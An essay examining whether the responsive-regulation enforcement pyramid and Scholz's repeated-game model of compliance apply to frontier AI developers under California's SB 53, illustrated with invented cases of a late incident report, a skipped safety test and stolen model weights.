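# Whether the enforcement pyramid's assumptions of repeated encounters and recoverable harm hold for frontier AI developers

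## What is the enforcement pyramid, and what does it assume?

Responsive regulation is the theory that government agencies should enforce the law against businesses according to how each business behaves. Officials try persuasion first, turn to harsher measures if the firm still does not comply, and ease off once it does. The best-known part of the theory is the enforcement pyramid, which arranges these responses in levels, from persuasion at the base to loss of the firm's licence at the top. The pyramid narrows because officials should need each level less often than the one below it. The standard account is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite.

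When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most scholars of regulation thought that only tough sanctions would make companies obey the law, while most working regulators favored persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite rejected both as general policies. They argued that companies that care only about money will exploit an agency that never punishes. But an agency that always punishes insults managers who meant to comply anyway, and it provokes whole industries into sharing methods of legal resistance. It also wastes money on litigation, and they remark that highly punitive mine inspectors will spend more time in court than in mines.

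The enforcement pyramid draws on a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, based on his experience with the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. He estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if they believed the agency could punish the 5 percent. These figures were one official's impression, not a measurement, but they explain the pyramid's design, in which punishment exists largely to keep persuasion working for everyone else.

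### The six rungs and the three rules

The example pyramid in the 1992 book has six levels. Suppose the rules forbid nursing homes to tie residents to their chairs, a practice Braithwaite came across in fieldwork, which reduces the number of staff a home needs. An inspector who finds it starts with persuasion, explaining the rule, discussing the reasons for it and agreeing with the manager on a plan to stop. If residents are still being tied up at the next visit, the agency sends a warning letter. If the letter fails, the agency imposes a civil penalty, a fine that needs no criminal conviction. The remaining levels are criminal prosecution, suspension of the home's licence and, as a last resort, permanent revocation.

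Fines and prosecution, the rungs just below the top two, deter by giving the owner a reason to comply. The top two rungs, suspending and revoking the licence, work by incapacitation, which means they remove the firm's ability to do harm whether or not the owner wants to comply.

Ayres and Braithwaite offered this ladder only as an illustration. They thought it might suit workplace safety, environmental protection or nursing homes, but not banking, and they were more interested in its form than its content. A graded set of responses carries over from one industry to another, along with three rules for using it: start low, escalate if the firm does not comply, and come back down when it does.

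Officials start at the bottom of the pyramid by default, whether or not they think well of the firm. They try the cheapest and least coercive response first because it often works, and because each case settled by talking leaves more money for inspecting other firms. If talking fails, they move up one level at a time, giving the firm fair warning and enough time to comply at each step. If the firm keeps refusing, each refusal should bring a heavier penalty than the last.

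De-escalation matters to the theory as much as escalation. Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite (2015), in *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, say regulators should de-escalate at the first opportunity. Forgiveness gives a firm a reason to reform. It also treats managers as people who meant to obey the law all along, and Ayres and John Braithwaite thought this helps them become such people. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) describes tax officers who weigh the seriousness of an offence and also consider how critical offenders are of their own conduct and how ready they are to make amends. Two taxpayers who owe the same sum may therefore be treated differently. She calls this the novel part of the approach and says it is hard for large bureaucracies to manage.

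Together, the three rules come close to the game theory strategy tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

### A second pyramid, for a whole industry

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second ladder, for entire industries instead of single firms, whose rungs are kinds of regulation instead of kinds of sanction. The bottom rung is self-regulation, in which the government negotiates a goal with the industry and lets the firms work out how to reach it. The next is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the government ratifies them, stepping in if the firm fails to enforce them. The third is command regulation with discretionary punishment, in which the government writes the rules and officials decide case by case whether to punish a violation. The top rung is command regulation with automatic punishment. Ayres and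 Braithwaite compare it to an army burning the bridges behind it to show the enemy that the army cannot retreat.

Each step up the pyramid gives the government more power to compel and makes regulation more rigid and hostile, so both sides have some reason to make the lower levels work. A firm may also follow its trade association's advice to cooperate on a particular rule, because legislators may impose a stricter regime on everyone if the industry as a whole lets that rule fail. Associations can end up disciplining members that put the others at risk.

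### From coal mines to tax offices

The enforcement pyramid came out of research on coal mining. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a 1989 seminar paper, Braithwaite traces it to his book on mine safety, *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), for which he studied 39 mining disasters. One premise he lists from that book is that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. He had mines and factories in mind, but the premise fits AI at least as well, and it is a large part of the pyramid's appeal there.

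At about the same time, the American scholar John Scholz reached similar advice using a mathematical model of firms that care only about keeping their costs down. The agreement impressed Braithwaite, who had started from interviews with executives who often said they wanted to do the right thing. Braithwaite recalls on his website that nobody called this work "responsive regulation" until Ayres joined it.

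Governments have widely adopted the idea. The Australian Taxation Office based its Compliance Model on it in 1998, and Valerie Braithwaite reports that tax authorities in the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Timor Leste, Indonesia and Pennsylvania then adapted that model. Ivec and Braithwaite's catalogue includes regulators of food, charities, civil aviation, mines, gene technology, and radiation and nuclear safety, so the theory has also been applied in fields where mistakes can cause serious harm. Scholars had cited the 1992 book more than 5,000 times by June 2020, according to *Responsive regulation in practice* (van der Heijden, 2020).

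These figures probably overstate how many agencies work this way. Ivec and Braithwaite gathered their examples from websites and public documents, and they concede that they often could not tell whether an agency practised the theory or merely endorsed it. Van der Heijden also suggests that some researchers may have reinterpreted ordinary enforcement as responsive regulation after the fact.

Most readers of Ayres and Braithwaite's book adopted the pyramid and ignored the rest. Ayres and Braithwaite described responsiveness as an attitude, not a set program, and gave much of their space to other devices, such as bringing citizens' groups into the dealings between regulator and firm. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential*, suggests that the pyramid caught on partly because it gives inspectors a theoretical justification for the professional autonomy they already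 want.

### Frontier AI developers, and three violations

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines the term in law. According to a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer also has annual gross revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that there are about five to eight large frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

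SB 53 sits low on the industry-wide pyramid. It requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes their governance, safety and security practices, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. This resembles enforced self-regulation because companies are legally required to write down their own practices. But SB 53 requires only publication, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the government to ratify what the firms wrote.

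Three invented violations, in rising order of gravity, will serve as test cases for the theory.

The mildest case is a late incident report. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Suppose a company takes 25 days to report an incident subject to the 15-day deadline. The report is complete and accurate, and the delay hurt nobody. California's attorney general could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

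A skipped safety test is more serious. Suppose a company has promised in its published framework to check, before every release, whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch a competing product, and the company releases its model without running the check. The model may turn out to be harmless, but neither the company nor the regulator knows whether it is, and the public is already using it.

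The most serious is a failure to secure a dangerous model. This time the company has run its tests, and they show that the model can give real help to someone planning a mass-casualty attack. The company decides not to release the model but protects it badly, and intruders copy its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. With enough computing hardware, the intruders can then run the model themselves, without the company's safeguards.

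### The four assumptions

The three rules are good advice only if certain assumptions about the regulator, the firm and the harm are true. Four of these assumptions matter most for AI developers.

The pyramid assumes that the regulator and the firm meet repeatedly. Escalation and forgiveness both happen at a later meeting, so neither gives a firm a reason to comply if it expects no later meeting. Nursing home regulation fits this assumption well. In the Australian system that Ayres and Braithwaite describe, an inspection team negotiates a draft report with the home, agrees on a plan of action, and may make follow-up visits over the next month or two to check progress. The team returns a year or two later and the process begins again.

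Officials must also be able to find out what a firm did soon enough for their response to matter. In nursing homes, inspectors could look for themselves, and Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspections in the United States and Australia rarely ended without a useful tip-off from staff.

Starting low on the pyramid assumes that harm is recoverable, meaning small or reversible enough that the regulator can still respond afterwards and society can still repair the damage. A regulator that begins by trusting firms will sometimes trust one that cheats, and it will find out only after the firm has taken advantage. In the theory, the cooperation of all the other firms justifies that loss. Ivec and Braithwaite allow an exception. If someone is sexually abusing a child, or toxic waste is pouring into a river, they say the regulator should skip the dialogue and stop the harm at once. In both examples,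 the harm is already under way when the regulator has to decide how to respond.

The remaining assumption is that firms believe the regulator can and will use its most severe sanction, even though it should almost never need to. Ayres and Braithwaite call such a regulator a "benign big gun". They expected that the more severe the top sanction was, the more cases would end at the base of the pyramid. They also expected that removing the top sanction would make it harder for officials to persuade firms at the base.

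## Why would a self-interested firm comply with a regulator that plays tit-for-tat?

The pyramid's rules of starting low, escalating and forgiving are easy to defend for managers who want to obey the law. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the rules to hold also for firms that care only about money, so they relied on John Scholz's model. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) treats enforcement as a repeated game, in which the same regulator and firm meet again and again. Firms in the model comply only if that is the cheapest policy over time, including sanctions.

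### The enforcement dilemma

Scholz started from two pollution cases he had investigated in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on changes to the production process that cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at considerably lower cost. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule in court, which delayed the modernization of its plant for several years. The firm then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency.

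In Scholz's illustration, a firm that cooperates spends $2 million a year and removes 100 tons of pollution, while a firm that fights spends $3 million and removes 75 tons. Trust could go wrong in two ways. A firm could mislead an agency that had agreed to be flexible, spending only $1 million and removing only 50 tons. Or an agency could wait until the firm had paid for its new process and then demand the scrubber as well, which would remove 125 tons and cost the firm $4 million.

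| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2m (reward, r); agency gets 100 tons (R) | Firm pays $4m (sucker, s); agency gets 125 tons (T) |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1m (temptation, t); agency gets 50 tons (S) | Firm pays $3m (punishment, p); agency gets 75 tons (P) |

Here, "comply" means "cooperate" in Scholz's sense, which is to do more than a purely self-interested firm would do under strict enforcement. An evading firm that faces a strict agency still ends up installing a scrubber, but both sides pay legal fees and miss out on a cheaper, cleaner solution.

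Suppose the firm and the agency will deal with each other only once, and each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. If the agency is flexible, the firm pays $1 million by evading and $2 million by complying. If the agency is strict, the firm pays $3 million by evading and $4 million by complying. Evasion is cheaper either way. Strict enforcement also removes 25 more tons of pollution whether the firm complies or evades. So the firm evades, the agency enforces strictly, and the firm pays $3 million to remove 75 tons. Both would have preferred compliance with flexible enforcement, where the firm pays $2 million and removes 100 tons.

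Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. By definition, its payoffs run in the order t > r > p > s, and 2r > s + t, so the players cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other. In the example, taking turns would cost the firm an average of $2.5 million a round, compared with $2 million for steady cooperation.

The worry was real even in the district where the two sides cooperated. The firm had to develop its new process without formal approval, and the agency had to give tacit consent without knowing whether the firm's estimates were accurate. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency discussed them only unofficially, by phone.

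### What the next round is worth

Repeated encounters can sustain cooperation, but only if the players don't know which round will be the last. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose work Scholz built on, explains why in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In a known last round, neither player can lose future cooperation by defecting, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

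A firm values the next round less than the present one. Scholz measures how much less with a discount parameter, w, which is the time discount (what a dollar in the next round is worth today) multiplied by the firm's estimate of the chance that there will be a next round. If the firm believes it is in the last round, w is zero.

Now suppose the agency plays tit-for-tat. It is flexible with every firm at the start, and from then on it enforces strictly against any firm that evaded in the previous round and is flexible with the rest. Scholz compares three policies a firm might follow against such an agency, adding up the payoffs from all rounds and multiplying by w once for each round of delay:

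- A firm that always complies gets r every time: r + wr + w²r + … = r/(1 − w).
- A firm that always evades gets t once and p ever after: t + wp + w²p + … = t + wp/(1 − w).
- A firm that alternates, evading in one round and complying in the next, gets t and s by turns: t + ws + w²t + w³s + … = (t + ws)/(1 − w²).

Always complying beats always evading when r > t(1 − w) + wp, which rearranges to w > (t − r)/(t − p). It beats alternating between evasion and compliance when r(1 + w) > t + ws, which rearranges to w > (t − r)/(r − s). These two comparisons are sufficient for a firm at the start of the game, because Axelrod showed that if neither always evading nor alternating does better against tit-for-tat than always complying, no other strategy does.

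Scholz then adds a firm that evaded last time and is having second thoughts. It will face strict enforcement in this round whatever it does, so a return to compliance means accepting the sucker payoff once before things improve. He works through this firm's options in the same way, combines the results with those for a new firm, and finds that two ratios always dominate the others. His condition for compliance is:

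w > the larger of (t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p)

Both ratios compare what the firm gains or saves now with what it stands to lose later. In (t − r)/(r − s), the numerator is the profit from cheating once, and the denominator is what the firm loses in the next round if it restores cooperation by complying while the agency is still strict. In (p − s)/(t − p), the numerator is what an evader saves now by continuing to evade instead of complying. The denominator is the value of the flexible treatment that complying would bring, even to a firm that means to exploit it. Scholz notes that his condition is somewhat stricter than necessary, so some firms that don't meet it will comply anyway.

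In the pollution example each ratio is $1 million divided by $2 million, so the threshold is 0.5. To estimate an ordinary firm's w, Scholz takes the cost of capital of an average industrial corporation, which financial experts at the time put at 18 to 20 percent. He treats the game as almost certain to continue for as long as the firm and the agency survive. A 20 percent cost of capital then gives w = 0.8, well above the threshold, and the firm complies. (Ayres and Braithwaite use the standard formula, one divided by one plus the interest rate, which gives 0.83. The conclusion is the same.)

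Putting the example's costs into the three sums shows how the choice depends on w. The figures are the firm's total discounted costs in millions of dollars.

| Discount parameter (w) | Always comply | Always evade | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (last round) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.64 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 11.7 |

At w = 0.8, a firm that always evades saves $1 million in the first round but ends up $3 million worse off than if it had always complied. At w = 0.5, every policy costs the firm the same, and below 0.5 evasion is the cheapest.

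The chance of another encounter matters as much as the interest rate. If the same firm, with its time discount of 0.8, thought it had only a 60 percent chance of meeting the agency again, its w would be 0.48 and it would evade. It would comply only if it thought the chance was above 62.5 percent.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold of 0.5 comes from one set of invented costs. Scholz also built a more general model to see what raises or lowers the threshold, using a hypothetical example about OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. In the base case, a firm's four possible costs are $9,000, $9,400, $9,800 and $10,000, which give a threshold of 0.67.

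Asking more of cooperative firms makes them less likely to keep cooperating. If the agency raises its standard so that complying costs another $150, the threshold for w rises to 0.92, and the firm with a 20 percent cost of capital would no longer comply. If complying costs another $400, it is no cheaper than a permanent fight, and the firm won't comply at any value of w. An agency can therefore set its standard of voluntary compliance too high even when every increase would benefit the public.

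By contrast, if the agency is flexible and lets firms meet the goal by cheaper methods that cut costs by 10 percent, the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.23. In an extreme case that Scholz reports, a California manufacturer saved millions of dollars by persuading the local air pollution agency to accept a thicker oil in place of a scrubber. The oil reduced emissions more than the scrubber would have.

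Sanctions also help, provided they fall less heavily on cooperative firms. Scholz supposes that an evasive firm facing a strict agency can expect $1,000 in sanctions. Complying reduces this by $150, and flexible enforcement reduces it by another $450 because inspectors uncover fewer violations. The threshold falls to 0.24. Only the two reductions affect this result, because the $1,000 cancels out of the calculation. A severe penalty that fell equally on cooperative and evasive firms would not encourage cooperation, but a larger penalty gives the agency more room to treat the two differently. Scholz's agency has only two settings, flexible and strict. Ayres and Braithwaite added the ladder of sanctions between them.

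Firms can arrive at cooperation without doing this algebra. Scholz assumes that they follow routines, reconsider them now and then, and have a better than even chance of picking a cheaper policy when they do, which they could manage by copying a more successful competitor. If firms choose correctly 90 percent of the time, about 90 percent of them will eventually cooperate. The agency does not need to know the firms' costs either, because it can find a workable standard by trial and error. But all of this takes many rounds and requires the environment to stay stable throughout.

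### When the agency is slow to find out

In the basic model, each side knows by the end of a round what the other did. Scholz relaxes this assumption by letting a round last as long as the agency needs to learn, with some chosen level of confidence, whether the firm complied.

If that takes one year, a payoff of $100 in the next round is worth $80 to a firm with an annual discount factor of 0.8. If it takes two years, the payoff is worth only $64, so w falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The threshold stays the same because doubling all the payoffs leaves their ratios unchanged. In the pollution example, the firm would still comply at 0.64. With a three-year delay, w would be 0.51, and with a four-year delay it would be 0.41 and the firm would evade. If the agency can never find out, the firm does better by cheating.

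Scholz thought this helped explain why some American agencies were more punitive than others. OSHA, which was known for strictness, had 1,515 sites for each inspector, spread across so many industries that an inspector could not know any of the sites well. The Food and Drug Administration's food processing and storage division had 77 sites per inspector and California's Milk and Dairy Division had 63, and both were known for cooperation.

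In an Australian study of 96 regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they regulated few companies, dealt with a single industry, or kept sending the same inspectors to the same firms. Ayres and Braithwaite read this as support for Scholz, but they admit that the same pattern would appear if inspectors had grown too close to the companies. Rotating inspectors, the usual protection against corruption, breaks up the relationships that the model depends on.

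Scholz's model also treats uncertainty only as delay, so its agency may learn late whether a firm complied but does not act on a mistaken belief. Real inspectors sometimes punish a firm that complied or forgive one that did not, and tit-for-tat works badly when they make such errors.

### What Axelrod's tournaments showed

Scholz's algebra shows how a firm should respond to an agency that plays tit-for-tat, but it does not show that the agency should choose that strategy over others. For that, Scholz relied mainly on two computer tournaments that Axelrod had run.

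Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program and won with an average of 504 points a game, compared with the 600 each that two players who always cooperate would earn. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few moves, and the top eight programs were all nice. He circulated the results and held a second tournament, in which the players did not know how long each game would last. Tit-for-tat won again among 62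 entries, some of which were attempts to improve on it.

From this, Scholz drew advice close to the pyramid's three rules. He also wanted an agency to behave simply enough that a firm could soon work out what the agency was doing. He considered the alternative of permanently blacklisting any firm with too long a record of minor evasions. That might deter occasional cheating, but a blacklisted firm would have no reason to reform.

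The tournaments did not show that tit-for-tat is the best strategy. Axelrod proved that, when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. For example, it is best to defect every time against a player who always defects, but never to defect against one who cooperates until the first defection and then never again. He also identified three programs that would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered them. One of them, the sample program he had sent contestants to show them the format, is more forgiving than tit-for-tat because it retaliates only after two defections in a row.

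One game from the first tournament shows why extra forgiveness can help. Tit-for-tat faced JOSS, a program that played the same way except that it defected without provocation about one time in ten. JOSS's first unprovoked defection, on move 6, led the two programs to take turns retaliating. Its second, on move 25, led both to defect on every remaining move. The final score was 241 to 236, where steady cooperation would have given each program 600. An inspector who mistakes an honest firm for a cheat could start the same kind of cycle, especially if the firm also retaliates.

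Later work has made the result look more dependent on its setting. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s code working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the reruns, so Axelrod's result was not a fluke. But the other entries suited tit-for-tat. Contestants already knew how well it had done, many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it, and the average program cooperated 75 percent of the time. When each move had a 1 percent chance of coming out wrong, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Among 272 strategies without such errors, the best original entry came 16th. That entry was a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat that can break out of cycles of retaliation.

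In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) divided the programs from Axelrod's first tournament into three groups, sent the winner of each group to a final, and worked out the result for every possible grouping. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) Tit-for-tat won only 11 percent of the time, against 30 percent for the most successful program. They also point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore the player it is facing. This matters little for regulation, because an agency that wants clean air does not need to outscore the firm. Their doubts about the payoffs matter more. In Axelrod's tournaments, a player lost 3 points by being cheated once and could earn them back in a single round of cooperation. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat might not win if one defection could wipe out the gains from a long run of cooperation,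 though they did not test this.

Scholz's threshold still holds, because it follows from the payoffs and not from the tournaments. But the case for tit-for-tat as general advice has weakened. Tit-for-tat does well among players who mostly want to cooperate, when mistakes are rare and no single betrayal does serious harm.

### Where Scholz expected cooperation to fail

Scholz discussed the limits of his argument in the last part of his paper, including the problem of poor information. He expected an agency that is unsure which firms are complying to judge them by their managers' attitude or the general state of the plant, and to settle for a lower standard than it could otherwise get.

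Another problem is that firms differ in their costs and in w, so the strictest standard each will comply with also differs. A standard lenient enough for the most reluctant firm is too lenient for the others, while firms that care less about the future won't comply with one set for the average firm. The agency could set a separate standard for each type of firm, but OSHA ran into political and legal trouble when it singled out particular industries.

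Outside pressure can change what the agency wants. In the pollution example, strict enforcement always gains the agency 25 tons. If flexibility brought political support that the agency valued as highly as 26 tons, it would be flexible with every firm, and firms would evade every time. Scholz calls this the enforcement equivalent of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Ayres and Braithwaite later modeled the same idea mathematically by having the agency give some weight to the firm's profits. Once that weight is large enough that the agency prefers being cheated to a fight, it stops retaliating and tit-for-tat breaks down. Pressure from the groups that a regulation protects can instead push an agency to be strict with every firm.

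An overzealous agency can also undermine cooperation on its own. Suppose it has a fixed budget and spends the money it saves on cooperative firms on more enforcement. If every firm complies, they all still face the full strict treatment. No firm can escape this by resisting alone, because the agency could concentrate its spare resources on that firm. The firms can resist together, but that brings back the legal battles.

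Cooperation also needs stable conditions. Scholz notes that changes in political leadership, statutes, court rulings and technology can disrupt it. Small random changes only slow its development, but changes that firms can foresee do more damage. If a firm expects that cooperation will stop benefiting it, or that it will deal with the agency less often, it has a reason to stop complying before the change arrives. New agencies are also at a disadvantage, because they have not yet learned which standard works and firms that learn by copying competitors have few examples.

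A company close to bankruptcy has a low w, meaning it gives little weight to future payoffs, so it will favor immediate gains. Scholz expected compliance to fall when interest rates rise, because higher rates also make future payoffs worth less today. He also cites his research with Syng Rhee, which found that firms falling behind their competitors were the most likely to break the law.

### The loss the agency absorbs

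Poor information, outside pressure and the other factors all affect whether the firm will comply or the agency will retaliate. Scholz says much less about what the agency loses by trusting a firm that cheats. He counts it as a strength of tit-for-tat that, against a firm that evades in every round, the agency gets the sucker payoff "only once". In the pollution example, the agency removes 50 tons in the first year, when it could have removed 75 by being strict from the start. The next year it is strict and removes 75. Against a firm that alternates between complying and evading, the agency takes this loss every other round, and across an industry it takes the loss at least once for every firm that cheats.

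Scholz assumes that the game continues unchanged after each loss. The firm and the agency both remain, the four payoffs stay the same, and the extra pollution from the first year does not make the second year any worse. He does not argue for this assumption, but it needs little defense when the loss is a year of excess hydrocarbon emissions.

The assumption is easy to miss because the condition for the firm to comply contains only the firm's own costs, not the agency's sucker payoff, S. If the first evasion did a thousand times more harm to the public and the firm's costs stayed the same, the threshold would still be 0.5. A firm just below it would still evade, and the agency would still find out a round too late, whether the harm was 50 tons of hydrocarbons or the theft of a dangerous AI model.

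## What does a ladder of sanctions add, and where did its authors expect it to fail?

Ayres and Braithwaite added rungs between Scholz's two settings and allowed for managers who want to do the right thing. They argued for both changes in *The Benign Big Gun*, the second chapter of their 1992 book, and described there several situations where they expected the approach to fail.

### Why managers obey rules that nobody enforces

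Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work. He and Brent Fisse interviewed executives of large companies that had been through public scandals. Serious damage to profits was not widespread, but the executives still cared deeply about their reputations. In nursing homes, he found that profit-making owners often agreed to expensive changes even where the authorities never took anyone to court. The owners said they agreed because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed.

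Braithwaite thought some of this talk was insincere, and he often saw executives fail to act on it. But Ayres and Braithwaite argue against dismissing all of it as hidden self-interest. If every honest act counts as disguised self-interest, no evidence could prove the theory wrong. The theory also doesn't help an inspector decide what to say to a manager who does care about the rules.

The homes balanced money and care in different ways. Some owners set a minimum standard of care, which was sometimes dismal but which they took seriously, and then made as much profit as they could. Two owners of poor homes kept caring for residents who had run out of money, at a substantial loss. Many church and charitable homes gave the best care they could without going broke. Other people behaved responsibly until the sum at stake passed some threshold, and then thought only of the money. Braithwaite's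 fieldwork could not show how common each type was.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the mix of motives among firms does not matter, because tit-for-tat is the best way to treat all of them. Scholz had already explained why this is true for firms that want only money. It works for different reasons with managers who want to do right. Persuasion and forgiveness preserve their goodwill, and punishing cheats shows honest firms that the system is fair.

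Because the economic and social theories agree here, the inspector does not need to know what the manager really wants. One inspector told Braithwaite that she liked to remind managers that everyone in the room cared about the residents. She knew some of them cared only about money, but none of them could say so.

The argument for tit-for-tat is weakest for people who are responsible only up to a point. Ayres and Braithwaite reason that if tit-for-tat is best for both the wholly responsible and the wholly greedy, it must be best for those who switch from one to the other. But a firm that switches only when the stakes are high will have a good record until then, so the regulator will have good reason to treat it gently when its conduct matters most. An AI company could file its incident reports on time for years and still skip a safety test when a rival is about to launch.

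### Keeping punishment in the background

A ladder that ends in severe penalties could spoil the goodwill that persuasion depends on. Ayres and Braithwaite respond with the example of an invented taxpayer called Smith, who thinks of a way to cheat on his tax return. It occurs to him that he could get into trouble, and then that cheating is wrong and he is an honest man. He never works out the odds of being caught. A month later, an auditor finds an innocent mistake and treats him as a crook, so Smith now cares only about beating the tax office. If the auditor had assumed a misunderstanding, Smith would probably have apologized and paid.

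According to the minimal sufficiency principle, the less forceful and noticeable the means of control, the more likely people are to adopt the rule as their own. An agency should therefore have severe sanctions available but go only as far up the ladder as it must. Ayres and Braithwaite criticize OSHA for doing the opposite with frequent small fines, which were irritating enough to destroy cooperation but too small to deter anyone.

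The evidence they offer for the principle comes mostly from psychology experiments on children and college students, who are very different from a company with a legal department. They quote a summary of more than 50 studies, which found that rewards, surveillance and deadlines can weaken people's motivation once the reward is gone, if people feel that these are meant to control them.

*Regulatory Capitalism*, a later book by Braithwaite, cites a study that comes closer. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson asked MBA students whether they would commit four types of corporate crime. Among students with personal moral codes, the codes predicted the answers better than the threat of sanctions did, though the threat mattered too. The study supports trying an ethical appeal first, but it is weak evidence of how executives behave with a product launch at stake, because the students were only describing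 what they would do. Braithwaite has kept the principle and extended it to ordinary crime, arguing that the limits of deterrence justify spending far less on imprisonment (Braithwaite 2018).

### Five offences and two sanctions

Goodwill aside, an agency with several sanctions can respond to offences that an agency with one or two cannot. Ayres and Braithwaite show this with a diagram of five offences, A to E in order of seriousness, and a law with only two punishments, X and Y. The public thinks X and Y are about right for the middling offences, C and D.

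| Offence | What the agency can do with only X and Y |
|---|---|
| A and B (minor) | Nothing, because the public would think either punishment too harsh |
| C and D (middling) | Impose a punishment that fits |
| E (gravest) | Impose a punishment that the public thinks too mild |

At the top of the scale, a bold enough firm may gain more by breaking the law than it would lose from any available punishment. At the bottom, the agency has powers it cannot use. The worst case is an agency whose only power is drastic, such as taking a television station off the air. Politicians and the public won't accept that for an ordinary violation, so firms can ignore the threat. A very harsh law can go largely unenforced for the same reason. If the law prescribes death for rape, for example, juries that think this excessive will not convict.

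Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding at least three sanctions, so that the agency can also respond suitably to A, B and E. More sanctions also make the agency harder to predict. A firm that wants to calculate its risk has to estimate how likely the agency is to use each one, which is expensive even with the best lawyers. This uncertainty gives officials room to bluff.

California's SB 53 works better at the bottom of this scale than at the top. Its civil penalty can be small, so the state can punish even a late incident report. But the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. If a company protected a dangerous model so badly that intruders copied it, a fine of that size would be too mild, as with offence E.

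### The gain from stalling

A firm can also exploit an agency without openly refusing to comply. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed in 1985 that firms often do better by holding out, even when the rule would otherwise be worth obeying. Because enforcement is usually a negotiation, a firm that holds out at least pays for compliance later, and it may persuade the agency to ask for less. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that this is a flaw in simple tit-for-tat, but they argue that the pyramid repairs it because a firm that holds out faces heavier penalties, more frequent inspections and closer monitoring by trade unions.

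Suppose a safety system costs $2 million, and a firm values a dollar next year at 80 cents today. Delaying the purchase by a year saves the firm $400,000. If the agency charges the same $300,000 fine for every year of delay, the firm will never buy the system, because paying the fine forever costs only $1.5 million in today's money.

Now suppose the fines rise from $100,000 in the first year to $300,000 in the second and $900,000 in the third. The firm will buy the system eventually, but the first two fines are too small to stop it from waiting two years. Paying them and buying the system later costs $1.62 million in today's money, which is less than buying it at once.

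If the agency moves up the same ladder every month instead of every year, the firm saves only about $37,000 by waiting for the next step, so even the first fine is enough to make it comply immediately. If the ladder starts with a warning letter that carries no fine, the firm delays complying by only a month.

Escalation therefore removes the gain from stalling only if the agency escalates quickly compared with how fast the firm benefits from delay. This is in tension with Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to escalate patiently. Delay mostly saves a polluter interest on the cost of equipment, but for an AI company in a race, a few weeks without a safety test could decide who launches first, so even monthly escalation might be too slow.

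### Firms that threats do not move

Ayres and Braithwaite did not expect even well-graded penalties to work on every firm. Some inspectors told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented the government's instructions so much that they let it put them out of business, though he never met one himself. *The Benign Big Gun* treats such owners as probably rare and hard to identify in advance, and warns that writing off a reasonable firm as hopeless could be a serious mistake, so it still recommends trying persuasion first. But fines would certainly fail against these owners, who might also do the most damage, so the agency needs the power to revoke a licence or move the residents elsewhere.

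Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, says incompetence is perhaps the most common reason why persuasion and penalties both fail. In 1992, Ayres and Braithwaite had suggested persuading struggling managers to take advice from consultants, but Braithwaite's later position was harder. His example is a nuclear power plant manager who lacks the engineering knowledge for the job. A fine won't supply that knowledge, so the manager has to be removed, and if the company's whole management is no better, the company must lose its licence. An AI company that wants to keep intruders out but can't may be in the same position.

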